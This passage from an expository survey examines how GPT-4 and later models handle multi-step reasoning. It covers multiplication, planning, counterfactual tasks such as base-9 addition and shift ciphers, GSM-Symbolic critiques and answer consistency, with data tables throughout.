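The graph has 14 nodes and a depth of 6, the length of its longest chain of dependent steps. Dziri and colleagues divide the number of nodes by the depth to get average parallelism, a rough measure of how many values the solver has to handle at once. Here it is about 2.3. Depth and average parallelism both grow quickly with the size of the numbers. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, and multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25, before any carrying or adding.

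### Accuracy by problem size

Dziri and colleagues ran their tests between January and May 2023, so their "gpt-4" was the March 2023 version. The scores below are for prompts that contained a few solved examples but no written steps.

| Digits | Single-digit products | GPT-3 (davinci-003) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| 3 × 2 | 6 | 49% | 82% | 88% |
| 4 × 2 | 8 | 21% | 45% | 76% |
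| 3 × 3 | 9 | 9% | 58% | 56% |
| 5 × 2 | 10 | 17% | 28% | 42% |
| 4 × 3 | 12 | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| 5 × 3 | 15 | 3% | 2% | 7% |
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| 5 × 5 | 25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4's accuracy falls gradually as the multiplication problems get larger, through 88, 76, 56, 42 and 18 per cent, with no sudden drop from nearly always right to nearly always wrong. GPT-3.5 follows a similar curve that starts to fall a little earlier, and the two models are level on three-digit numbers. The largest gap between them is 31 points, on four-digit by two-digit problems, compared with 49 points between davinci-003 and GPT-3.5. For multiplication at least, GPT-4 extended an ability that GPT-3.5 already had.

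GPT-4's accuracy falls faster than it would if every step were equally reliable. GPT-4 got 56 per cent of the problems with nine products right. If each product had the same independent chance of success, it should have got about 36 per cent of those with sixteen right, but it got only 3 per cent. One reason is that longer problems also need more carrying and adding, which the number of products leaves out. Another may be that the values a model has to handle in parallel interfere with one another. Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy fell as average parallelism rose. Long numbers alone were not the problem, because GPT-4 multiplied a five-digit number by a single digit correctly 95 per cent of the time.

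Partial credit would make the decline look much gentler, but it would include credit for digits that a model can learn to fill in without carrying out the multiplication. On five-digit by five-digit problems without examples, GPT-4 got the first two digits of the product right 98 per cent of the time and the last digit essentially always. The last digit of the product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and knowing the first digits of the two numbers removes 79 per cent of the uncertainty about the product's first digit. The middle digits, however, depend on nearly all of the partial results.

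GPT-4's accuracy on the puzzles and the number-picking problem also fell as the problems grew. Neither set of results suggests a size at which the model went from perfect accuracy to failure.

### Steps on the page and steps in the network

For the multiplication scores, GPT-4 had to give the answer without writing out its working. Dziri and colleagues also gave it examples that spelled out every product, carry and sum. The examples raised its accuracy at most problem sizes on all three tasks, but accuracy still fell towards zero on the largest problems.

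Stechly and colleagues measured the same effect on GPT-4 Turbo with three tasks that they could make any length. In the first, a coin starts heads up, a series of people each flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to say which side ends up on top. In the second, the model has to join the last letters of a list of words. In the third, it has to evaluate an arithmetic expression, such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)), in which every number and every intermediate result is a single digit.

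| Task | Answer only | Told to think step by step | Examples with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 56% | 96% | 99% |
| Last letters | 10% | 53% | 51% |
| Single-digit arithmetic | 24% | 56% | 50% |

These are averages over problems of all lengths, so the values depend on how many long problems the team included. The effect of written steps is clearest in the coin task. Guessing would score 50 per cent, so GPT-4 Turbo would seem hardly able to do the task if it were tested only without written steps. With them, it made no mistakes on problems with up to four people and only occasional mistakes after that, and its accuracy did not fall below 90 per cent until there were 31 people. That corresponds to a per-step reliability of about 99.7 per cent. Accuracy fell much faster on the other two tasks, although written steps helped there too.

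A claim about how many steps GPT-4 can manage therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the model could write them down. GPT-4 kept most of its accuracy on Hagendorff and colleagues' trick questions when told to answer briefly, but those questions needed only a step or two.

Some questions need no calculation, only two steps that the model doesn't write out. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model that has never seen the two facts together has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother's name. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for these steps inside the network. This required access to the parameters, so they used Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters rather than GPT-4. Their 45,595 questions combined facts in 52 ways.

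To test the first step, the team changed a prompt about another song, such as "Thriller", into one about "Superstition". The network's internal signal for "Stevie Wonder" became stronger in about 70 per cent of cases. To test the second, they strengthened that signal artificially. In about 60 per cent of cases, the model's answer moved towards the one it gives when asked directly about Stevie Wonder's mother. Both happened in about 40 per cent of cases, against 25 per cent if each had an even chance. But two unrelated events with frequencies of 70 and 60 per cent would coincide 42 per cent of the time, so the average is weak evidence that the steps work as a unit. For nearly a quarter of the combinations, however, both steps worked in more than 80 per cent of cases.

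The ability to combine two facts looks graded, and it depends heavily on the kind of fact. Larger LLaMA-2 models were clearly better at the first step, retrieving the intermediate fact, but no better at the second, using it. This complicates the idea that scale alone brings multi-step reasoning. Yang and colleagues looked for only one route through the network, and they think the models may also combine facts in ways their method would miss.

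### Why long problems fail

Dziri and colleagues give two explanations for the decline. One is that small errors accumulate. The other is that the model has no general procedure and instead matches parts of a problem to calculations in its training data.

Their mathematical version of the first explanation extends the multiplication of per-step probabilities by allowing for recovery. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step, c the highest chance that a wrong intermediate result leads back to a right one, and sₙ the chance of being right after n steps. Then

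sₙ ≤ (1 − ε − c) · sₙ₋₁ + c

and as n grows, this upper limit approaches c/(c + ε). With an error rate of 5 per cent and a recovery rate of 0.1 per cent, accuracy on very long problems can't exceed about 2 per cent. If the recovery rate is 20 per cent, the limit is 80 per cent. Dziri and colleagues assume that recovery is a rare coincidence, which is reasonable for a model that writes each step once and moves on. It is a poor assumption for a reasoning model that checks its work and goes back. The proof therefore gives a good reason to expect GPT-4 to fail on long problems, but not to expect the same of every language model.

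The evidence for pattern matching comes from GPT-3, which Dziri and colleagues could train further. They trained it on about 1.8 million multiplications, up to four digits by two. It became almost perfect on sizes in its training data but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples included every written step. Training it for far longer, which cost $50,000 for the version without written steps, did not help. When the team compared the computation graphs of test problems with the training data, the problems GPT-3 solved shared more of their parts with the training examples than the problems it got wrong.

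Written steps were also a poor guide to how the trained model reached its answers. On four-digit by two-digit problems, which were new to the version trained with written steps, 82.3 per cent of its correct answers followed working that contained at least one error. Most of those answers should have been wrong if they had depended on the written steps.

The fine-tuned GPT-3 has a sharp limit that GPT-4 lacks, and where that limit falls depends on what the model was trained on. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the analysis on GPT-4, because its training data is secret. If that data contains many short multiplications, fewer medium ones and hardly any long ones, matching would also produce a gradual decline. The shape of GPT-4's curve is therefore not enough to tell which of the two explanations is right.

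Dziri and colleagues classified the errors in GPT-4's written steps. A local error is a wrong calculation from correct inputs, and a propagation error is a correct calculation from wrong inputs. Propagation errors were usually more common, which the team took as a sign that the model can do single steps but can't combine them. The same pattern would appear if the model combined steps correctly but made occasional slips, since one early slip passes wrong inputs to every later step that depends on it.

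Stechly and colleagues argue that accumulated errors don't explain why accuracy falls on longer problems. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Llama models correctly answered all 118 calculations that combine two single digits and give a single-digit result. Yet GPT-4 Turbo failed on long chains made up only of these calculations. The researchers concluded that the model had trouble learning the procedure, not carrying it out.

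This shows that faulty arithmetic is not the cause, but at each step of a long chain the model also has to find the innermost brackets and copy the rest of the expression without dropping or changing anything. Both tasks probably get harder as the expression gets longer. Errors in either task could also accumulate, and the 118 isolated calculations would not reveal them.

### Stacking blocks

Planning problems test a different sort of multi-step reasoning, because the solver has to choose the steps as well as carry them out. In Blocksworld, a standard example, the solver has to rearrange coloured blocks, which stand on a table or on one another, into a given stack, moving only blocks that have nothing on top. A program can check any proposed plan.

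*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested a series of OpenAI models on 600 such problems, with three to five blocks each. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 produced a valid plan for 206 of them, or 34 per cent. GPT-3.5 solved 37 and the original GPT-3 solved 6. Asking GPT-4 to keep track of the blocks' positions in writing raised its total only to 214. Of 50 people who each tried one problem, 39 succeeded. On a harder task, moving packages between cities by truck and aeroplane, GPT-4 solved 28 of 200 problems and GPT-3.5 solved one.

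GPT-4's gain over GPT-3.5 is much larger here than in multiplication, but its planning ability is still partial, since it solves only about a third of problems with at most five blocks. The team took 50 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed and had a checking program point out the errors in each plan, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of them, after fewer than four rounds on average. The checker did part of the work, and on such small problems repeated attempts can succeed partly by elimination. Even so, GPT-4 could solve most of the problems it had failed when it had some help.

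Stechly and colleagues used an even simpler version, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack of 3 to 20 blocks. The model only has to find the bottom block and add the others in order. GPT-4 solved 3.8 per cent of 261 such problems without examples, and 59.3 per cent when the prompt demonstrated the method on stacks of two and three blocks. Accuracy fell as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. The team takes this as evidence of pattern matching, because someone who had understood the method could apply it to any height.

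That reasoning is fair but incomplete, because the overall score shows that the decline was not immediate. Unless most of the 261 stacks were very short, GPT-4 must have built many with well over three blocks. It apparently extended the method somewhat beyond the examples, with decreasing reliability, as would be expected if the ability were graded. Without examples, the later GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4, at 19.1 per cent, but with the demonstration it scored lower, at 40.6 per cent.

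The wording of a planning problem, as well as the number of steps, affects how difficult it is for GPT-4. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave the actions and relations misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block, GPT-4's score without examples fell from 210 of 600 problems to 1, even though the plans were the same length. Kambhampati (2024) explains in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that disguising the names makes it harder for a model to retrieve something close to a known plan but would not affect a real search for a plan. These results suggest that much of GPT-4's planning depended on familiar words.

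Later models solve most problems of this size. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, solved 92 per cent of 300 Blocksworld puzzles using written steps. It solved only 18 per cent when the names were disguised, so it planned much better than GPT-4 but still had GPT-4's weakness with disguised names. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 per cent over four sets of planning problems, two of which had disguised names. GPT-5 mini averaged 77 per cent, and its results varied widely between the sets.

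### The argument that GPT-4 cannot reason at all

In *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023), Konstantine Arkoudas accepts that GPT-4 was a great improvement on GPT-3.5 but denies that it can reason. He defines reasoning as drawing conclusions from premises and, above all, justifying them. He concentrates on deductive reasoning, in which the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. A correct answer is not enough to show reasoning under this definition, because a model can reach it by recognising a familiar question or a superficial cue. An evaluator therefore has to read the explanation too.

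For this reason he distrusts large test sets. Many are multiple-choice, and because OpenAI keeps its training data secret, nobody can be sure that GPT-4 had not already seen the questions or close variants. He instead used 21 simple problems. He wrote most of them himself, altered the rest to make them harder to recognise, and examined the answers one by one. By his account, GPT-4 solved none of the problems, and its explanations contained elementary errors.

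Arkoudas anticipates the objection that people make mistakes too. He distinguishes slips, which a competent person makes when tired and soon corrects, from errors that show the person lacks a concept, such as what it means for one statement to follow from another. If a person kept making GPT-4's errors under repeated questioning, he would conclude that the person could not reason, and would suspect that any impressive answers elsewhere came from memory or cheating.

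He is right to insist on reading the explanations, because the fine-tuned GPT-3 reached some correct products through faulty working. Persistent errors are also better evidence of a missing ability than a single wrong answer. But he can dismiss the successes only by assuming that reasoning is a single competence that a system either has or lacks. If the ability is graded, a model will fail some problems badly and solve others properly, and the failures don't show that the successes are fake.

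A small set of chosen problems also can't measure how often a model fails, because the result depends on which problems the tester picks. For example, someone who tested GPT-4 on 21 products of two four-digit numbers would have had about an even chance of seeing it get all of them wrong. With two-digit numbers, it would probably have made at most one mistake, and neither result would establish whether GPT-4 can multiply.

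Arkoudas's conclusion applies to GPT-4 as it was in 2023. His examples support the narrower claim that its deductive reasoning was unreliable on unfamiliar problems, including some that look easy. He does not claim that language models can never reason. He considers it implausible that a system built on a language model will match a well-trained engineer of average intelligence, but thinks only tests of particular systems can settle the matter.

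### Collapse and progress in reasoning models

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper from Apple, raised the question of a sharp limit again by reporting that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed once puzzles passed a certain size. Critics replied that some solutions were too long for the models' output limits and that some puzzles had no solution.

How researchers measure problem size partly determines whether a decline in accuracy looks like a collapse. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a pile of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time and never recovers from an error.

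| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

If this model's accuracy is plotted against the number of disks, it appears to collapse somewhere between 8 and 12. But the model is equally reliable at every move, and its accuracy would follow an ordinary exponential decline if plotted against the number of moves. A collapse in accuracy on this puzzle is therefore compatible with a graded ability.

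A limit on output length causes a real break in accuracy that is unrelated to reasoning. If each move in the Tower of Hanoi took ten tokens and the model could write 64,000, it could write out a full solution for 12 disks but not for 13. Any solver would also score zero on an unsolvable puzzle. To show a limit on reasoning, a study would have to rule out both causes and find that accuracy drops faster than the growing number of moves can explain.

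The largest improvement on long problems came with reasoning models, not GPT-4. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new planning problems of eight kinds, many of them far larger than those GPT-4 faced in 2023. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some need more than a thousand steps. They checked every plan with a program and also tested a version of the problems with all names replaced by random strings.

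| Model | Reasons at length before answering | Solved, of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 245 | 231 |

The best conventional planning program in the comparison solved 234 problems. Corrêa and colleagues call the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 dramatic and think training for reasoning probably explains it. The gap between scores of 20 and 157 is the best candidate for a break in these results. But no model scored between those numbers, and GPT-4.1 solved problems of five of the eight kinds, so it did not lack the ability entirely. Above the gap, the scores rise in moderate steps.

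The number of steps a reasoning model can handle also depends on the kind of problem. GPT-5 solved all 45 problems about tightening nuts with spanners, but only 14 of 45 about planning routes for planetary rovers. Its longest valid plan, for operating a lift, had 1,729 steps. A model that got each step right 99 per cent of the time and could not recover from mistakes would complete a plan of that length about once in 35 million attempts. GPT-5 must therefore have been far more reliable than that on this problem, although operating a lift is repetitive and one success is not enough to estimate a success rate.

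## Whether GPT-4's reasoning survives changes to familiar problems

Misleading names ruined GPT-4's planning on Blocksworld problems, even though the plans had as many steps as before. This counts against a discrete ability to reason, because a model with a general method should do about equally well on common and rare forms of the same problem if they are equally hard. If GPT-4's ability is graded and tied to familiarity, accuracy should fall as the form gets rarer.

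Ordinary benchmarks can't distinguish between these predictions because of training-data contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training text. A model can then recall an answer without working it out. Outsiders can't check GPT-4's training data for the questions because the data is secret. Writing new questions of a familiar type solves only part of the problem, since a model that wasn't trained on a particular sum may have been trained on millions like it. Some researchers therefore change the rules of the task, which is a harder test than rewording a question because rewording leaves the right answer the same.

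### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tasks, each in two versions, one with the usual rule and one with an altered rule. The simplest is adding two-digit numbers in base 10 and in base 9. The procedure is the same in both, except that base 9 has no digit above 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. For 57 plus 26 in base 9, the right-hand column adds up to thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so its digit is 4 and the 1 carries. Then 5, 2 and the carried 1 make 8, so the answer is 84, compared with 83 in base 10.

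The team gave the March 2023 version of GPT-4 1,000 additions in each of five bases. Outside base 10, they used only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so a model that added in base 10 anyway would get every one wrong. To check whether GPT-4 understood each base, they also asked it which number comes after a given one. In base 9, for example, 30 follows 28.

| Base | GPT-3.5, with written steps | GPT-4, answer only | GPT-4, with written steps | GPT-4 names the next number |
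|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98% |
| 9 | 9.8% | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |
| 11 | 2.7% | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91% |
| 16 | 17.7% | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100% |

GPT-4's score in base 9 fits neither form of the discrete claim. With a general method of addition, it should have scored much closer to 98 per cent, and with no method beyond base 10, it should have scored about zero, because ordinary addition always gives the wrong answer on these sums. Misunderstanding the base explains little of the drop. If GPT-4 misread the rule as often in the sums as it did when naming the next number, its score would have fallen by about 10 points, but it fell by 60.

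Familiarity explains more of the drop. All four models in the study did better in bases 8 and 16 than in the less common bases 9 and 11, and the gap was clearest when they answered without writing out steps.

GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 also depends on the base. Both models are almost perfect in base 10, but GPT-4 is 54 points ahead in base 11. Some other models score between the two. An early version of Anthropic's Claude scored 22.3 per cent in base 8 and 32.4 per cent in base 16 without writing out its steps. GPT-4's lead in the unusual bases is still large, and it is better evidence of a general gain than its perfect score in base 10.

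GPT-4's scores fell on the other tasks too. The scores below are for prompts that asked for written steps. The last column shows how often GPT-4 passed a simple test of whether it understood the altered rule.

| Task | Altered rule | Usual rule | Altered rule | Understood the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what a program prints | Positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
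| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | One matching rule is reversed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Give the positions of objects in a room | North and south swap places | 98.0% | 71.0% | 100% |

The drop ranges from 16 points to nearly 50. GPT-4 comes closest to showing no ability in chess with swapped pieces, where it scored 53.6 per cent on 400 openings, not clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It could identify where the pieces stood but apparently couldn't use that information to follow a game.

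Some altered tasks may be harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity. For example, one task asked for a particular note of a well-known tune. A musician naming it in an unusual key may recall it in the usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that the altered versions are only less common, so GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training, and unfamiliarity could lower its performance more than they measured. GPT-4 tended to do better on the altered version of a task where it did better on the usual one, which suggests that part of its method carries over. They conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

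### One cipher with 25 settings

When an altered rule differs from the usual one by a single number, it is hard to argue that the altered rule is more difficult. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Decoding means counting back the same number of places, and the method is identical for all 25 possible shifts.

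Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are much more common in web text than the rest. Writers use 1 as the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide hints and spoilers. The team gave the June 2023 version of GPT-4 the same 100 news sentences in every shift, named the shift each time and included an example.

| Shift | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 82% |
| 2 | 0% | 2% |
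| 3 | 0% | 76% |
| 13 | 21% | 51% |
| Each of the others | 0% | under 3% |

The difficulty of counting can't explain why GPT-4 decodes ciphers that shift letters by 1 or 3 but not by 2. Familiarity can explain it, although GPT-4's performance doesn't perfectly match how common each shift is. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the public collection of web text that McCoy and colleagues searched, yet GPT-4 did worse on it than on 1 or 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents than that collection.

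The scoring exaggerates the table's contrast between the three abilities GPT-4 appears to have and the 22 it appears to lack. An answer seems to have counted only if the whole sentence was right. For a sentence with 24 letters and independent errors, a score of 82 per cent corresponds to getting each letter right 99.2 per cent of the time, and a score of 2 per cent to 85 per cent of the time. One failure that fits this reading came with a shift of 2, when GPT-4 decoded "Well, if they don't come, so be it" as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it", which is wrong but recognisable. With a shift of 8, though, it turned a sentence about another possible reason into advice to think and then be silent, and partial credit would not have helped that answer.

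GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. When decoding messages whose letters had been shifted by 13 places, it was correct 51 per cent of the time if the message was an ordinary sentence, but 13 per cent of the time if it was a jumble of words. A program that shifted letters would do equally well on both. GPT-4's errors tended to replace an unlikely message with a more likely one.

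Familiarity affects sorting as well as ciphers. GPT-4 sorted words correctly 80 per cent of the time in alphabetical order and 32 per cent in reverse. It sorted numbers correctly 82 per cent of the time in ascending order and 80 per cent in descending order, and web text mentions these two orders about equally often. The results for numbers, which serve as a control, show that GPT-4 had no general difficulty with sorting backwards.

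The low scores are not good evidence that GPT-4 was incapable of the rare tasks, because McCoy and colleagues mostly used plain prompts without written steps. The scores do support their claim that rare forms are harder. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, found that OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason, did much better than earlier models on many of the tests but was still sensitive to probability in the same ways. By contrast, random names barely lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score in Corrêa and colleagues' planning tests.

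### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

The most direct dispute over whether such failures show a missing ability concerns letter-string analogies. If "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? The usual answer is "i j k m", because the last letter moves forward by one. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved problems like this as well as people or better, without training on the task. They called this an emergent capacity for analogical reasoning.

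Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might be reproducing its training data. They put the same problems in a made-up alphabet that begins x, y, l, k, w, b, f, z, t, n. Here "x y l k" changes to "x y l w", so "b f z t" should change to "b f z n". They argued that the order of the letters should make no difference if GPT-3 could reason by analogy in general. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the test to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using alphabets with 2 to 20 letters moved. They also asked for the next letter in each alphabet, to check that the models could follow the new order. The GPT models did worse in the unfamiliar alphabets.

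Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, accept that result but explain it differently. To solve a problem in a shuffled alphabet, a model has to count how far apart two letters are, and language models are bad at counting. GPT-4 solved only 21.7 per cent of their shuffled problems. When they asked it for the distance between two letters at most two places apart, it was right 10.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among the few possible answers.

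The team then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. It solved the shuffled problems about as well as people did. Although the team had not told it to use code in this way, GPT-4 wrote programs to look up each letter's position and solved the rest of each problem itself. When the team told the same version not to use code, its score fell back to 22.5 per cent, so the improvement came from running the code and not from another difference between the versions. Writing out its steps without code helped much less.

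The experiment shows that the original failures were poor evidence against analogical reasoning. GPT-4 could find and apply the rule once it had the positions, and it identified on its own that it needed them. Its errors also resembled people's, in that 38 per cent followed a simpler but valid rule, compared with 39 per cent for people in an earlier study.

But running the code removes the unfamiliar part of the problem. Once a program replaces the letters with their positions, "x y l k" becomes 1, 2, 3, 4 and "x y l w" becomes 1, 2, 3, 5. These are ordinary number sequences, and GPT-4's training data must contain many like them. Webb and colleagues reply that people also solve strange problems by turning them into familiar ones. That is true, and it is part of what analogy is for, but it doesn't follow that GPT-4 can reason the same way in the unfamiliar alphabet.

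For multi-step reasoning, this makes the code a workaround, because finding the positions is one of the steps and GPT-4 could not do it reliably without help. GPT-4 with a counting program is a different system from GPT-4 alone, just as a model with a harness that keeps track of its plan is different from the model alone. The reply is therefore better evidence for a general ability to form analogies than for a general ability to reason through many steps.

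### School mathematics with new numbers

Arithmetic in base 9 and shuffled alphabets are strange tasks, and a milder change might hurt GPT-4's performance less. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 questions that need the same steps as the originals. They tested 25 models, including GPT-4o but not the original GPT-4.

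Scores were lower on the new versions than on the original questions, and changing the numbers lowered them more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was also unusually high compared with the range of scores on the new versions. The team suggests contamination as one explanation. It also suspects that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

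For GPT-4o, the GPT-4-class model in the study, however, the team describes the drop as negligible. This suggests that the model's method for school mathematics worked about as well with new numbers as with old ones. That result would be expected if the ability were discrete, but also if it were graded and the new versions were nearly as familiar as the originals.

The drops in other models may also be smaller than they look. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) criticised the study's analysis in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*. Chance alone produces large swings in scores on sets of 100 questions. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of getting each question right, its best and worst scores over 50 such sets will typically be about 18 points apart. The gaps that Mirzadeh and colleagues highlight as surprising are just over 12 points for one model and about 15 for another.

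Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models. Fifty versions of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, so they used a model that allows for how hard each question is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · v + uᵢ

Here p is the chance of a right answer, v is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original, and uᵢ adjusts for the difficulty of question i. If new versions are no harder than the originals, b is zero. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. Contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported, the new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and this difference explained four of the eight changes. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, so they can lower a model's score even if it hasn't memorised the original questions.

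A statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out a drop, particularly with only 100 original questions. Długosz and colleagues also left out OpenAI's models because of the cost, so they didn't test GPT-4o directly. But their analysis removes much of the reason to treat the benchmark as proof that language models in general can't reason.

Running code helped greatly with the analogies, but it did not help in another 2026 study, *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, which compared written steps with two code-based methods on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. Written steps lost the least accuracy when the problems changed, although the differences were not significant. Code can help only where calculation or counting is the weak point, which is seldom the case in grade-school problems.

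The largest drops in GSM-Symbolic, up to 65 per cent, came from adding a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Some of these clauses are ambiguous, which weakens the drops as evidence that models follow patterns without understanding the question. If a question about how many apples a stall can sell mentions that six of them are bruised, subtracting six is a defensible reading. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test with leading models from 2026 and found that the effect shrank drastically without the clauses that might change the calculation. The post is informal, and newer models may fail for different reasons than the 2024 models did. Still, anyone using the original figure as evidence about GPT-4-class models would first have to remove the ambiguous questions.

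### Competence and performance

People also find base 9 awkward, but that doesn't mean they can't add. Linguists, following Noam Chomsky's work in 1965, distinguish competence, which is what someone knows how to do, from performance, which is what they manage on a given occasion with limited time, memory and attention. A speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Similarly, someone who thinks reasoning is a discrete capability could say that GPT-4 has it in full and that unfamiliar problems only impair its performance.

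This is a good reply to anyone who takes a drop in accuracy as proof that GPT-4 cannot reason. It is less clear that this supports a discrete ability, because anyone defending that view must also explain what interferes with the ability. A person adding in base 9 has to resist old habits and needs more time, but Wu and colleagues expect that people given enough time would get the sums right. Writing out steps, GPT-4's nearest equivalent to extra time, raised its accuracy in base 9 only from 23 to 39 per cent and lowered its accuracy in base 8.

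Worked examples in the prompt are a better test. They show GPT-4 what to write at each step, so they should help it use an ability it already has.

| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 79.7% | 99.9% | 68.4% | 70.6% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

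The reply is convincing for base 8. One example could hardly teach GPT-4 a new kind of arithmetic, so it probably already had the method, and its first score of 60 per cent understated what it could do. In base 9, accuracy rises slowly with more examples and begins to level off. After 16 examples GPT-4 still gets more than one sum in ten wrong, compared with one in a thousand in base 10. Some of the improvement may also come from learning from the examples. Even if all of it reflects existing competence, that competence is nearly perfect in bases 8 and 10 and incomplete in the other three, so it still varies by degree.

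The cipher results are even harder to explain as a failure of performance rather than competence. Whatever prevents GPT-4 from decoding a shift of 2 would have to mostly not affect shifts of 1 and 3, which rules out limits on memory or counting. Only unfamiliarity fits this pattern, and a competence that appears only on familiar forms predicts the same scores as an ability graded by familiarity.

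The distinction is most useful when someone defending a discrete ability names the obstacle in advance and then removes it, as Webb and colleagues did with counting. Without such a test, any failure could be called a lapse in performance, so no result could be evidence against the ability.

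## Whether GPT-4's separate answers agree with one another

The second half of the claim about GPT-4 is that it uses concepts consistently over long stretches of text. In the simplest test of consistency, which doesn't require long text, a researcher asks two related questions in separate prompts and checks whether both answers can be true. The second prompt doesn't include the first answer, so any agreement has to come from the model's parameters.

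### Kinds of consistency

"Consistency" covers several relations between answers, and a model may do well on one and badly on another.

| Kind | What a consistent model does |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Gives the same answer to "Is Lima bigger than Quito?" and "Does Lima have more people than Quito?", if both mean population |
| Negation | Puts the chance of no rain tomorrow at 70% if it puts the chance of rain at 30% |
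| Order | Judges whether two sentences mean the same regardless of which comes first |
| Linked beliefs | Never rates a team as more likely to win a tournament than to reach the final |
| Intermediate results | Gives the same answer to (2 × 3) + 4 as to 6 + 4, if it thinks that 2 × 3 is 6 |
| Reversal | Can name the capital of Australia if it knows which country Canberra is the capital of |
| Definition and use | Writes haikus with five, seven and five syllables if it defines them that way |

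Most of these checks work even when nobody knows the right answer, so researchers can apply them to forecasts. For the same reason, a model can pass them and still be wrong. A model that gives every event a 50 per cent chance never contradicts itself under paraphrase or negation, but its forecasts don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

### How much agreement accuracy explains

Although consistency and accuracy are different things, one affects the other. Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions that mean the same, gets each right with probability a, and makes its errors independently. Its answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

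P(agreement) = a² + (1 − a)²

| Accuracy | Agreement with independent errors | Lowest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

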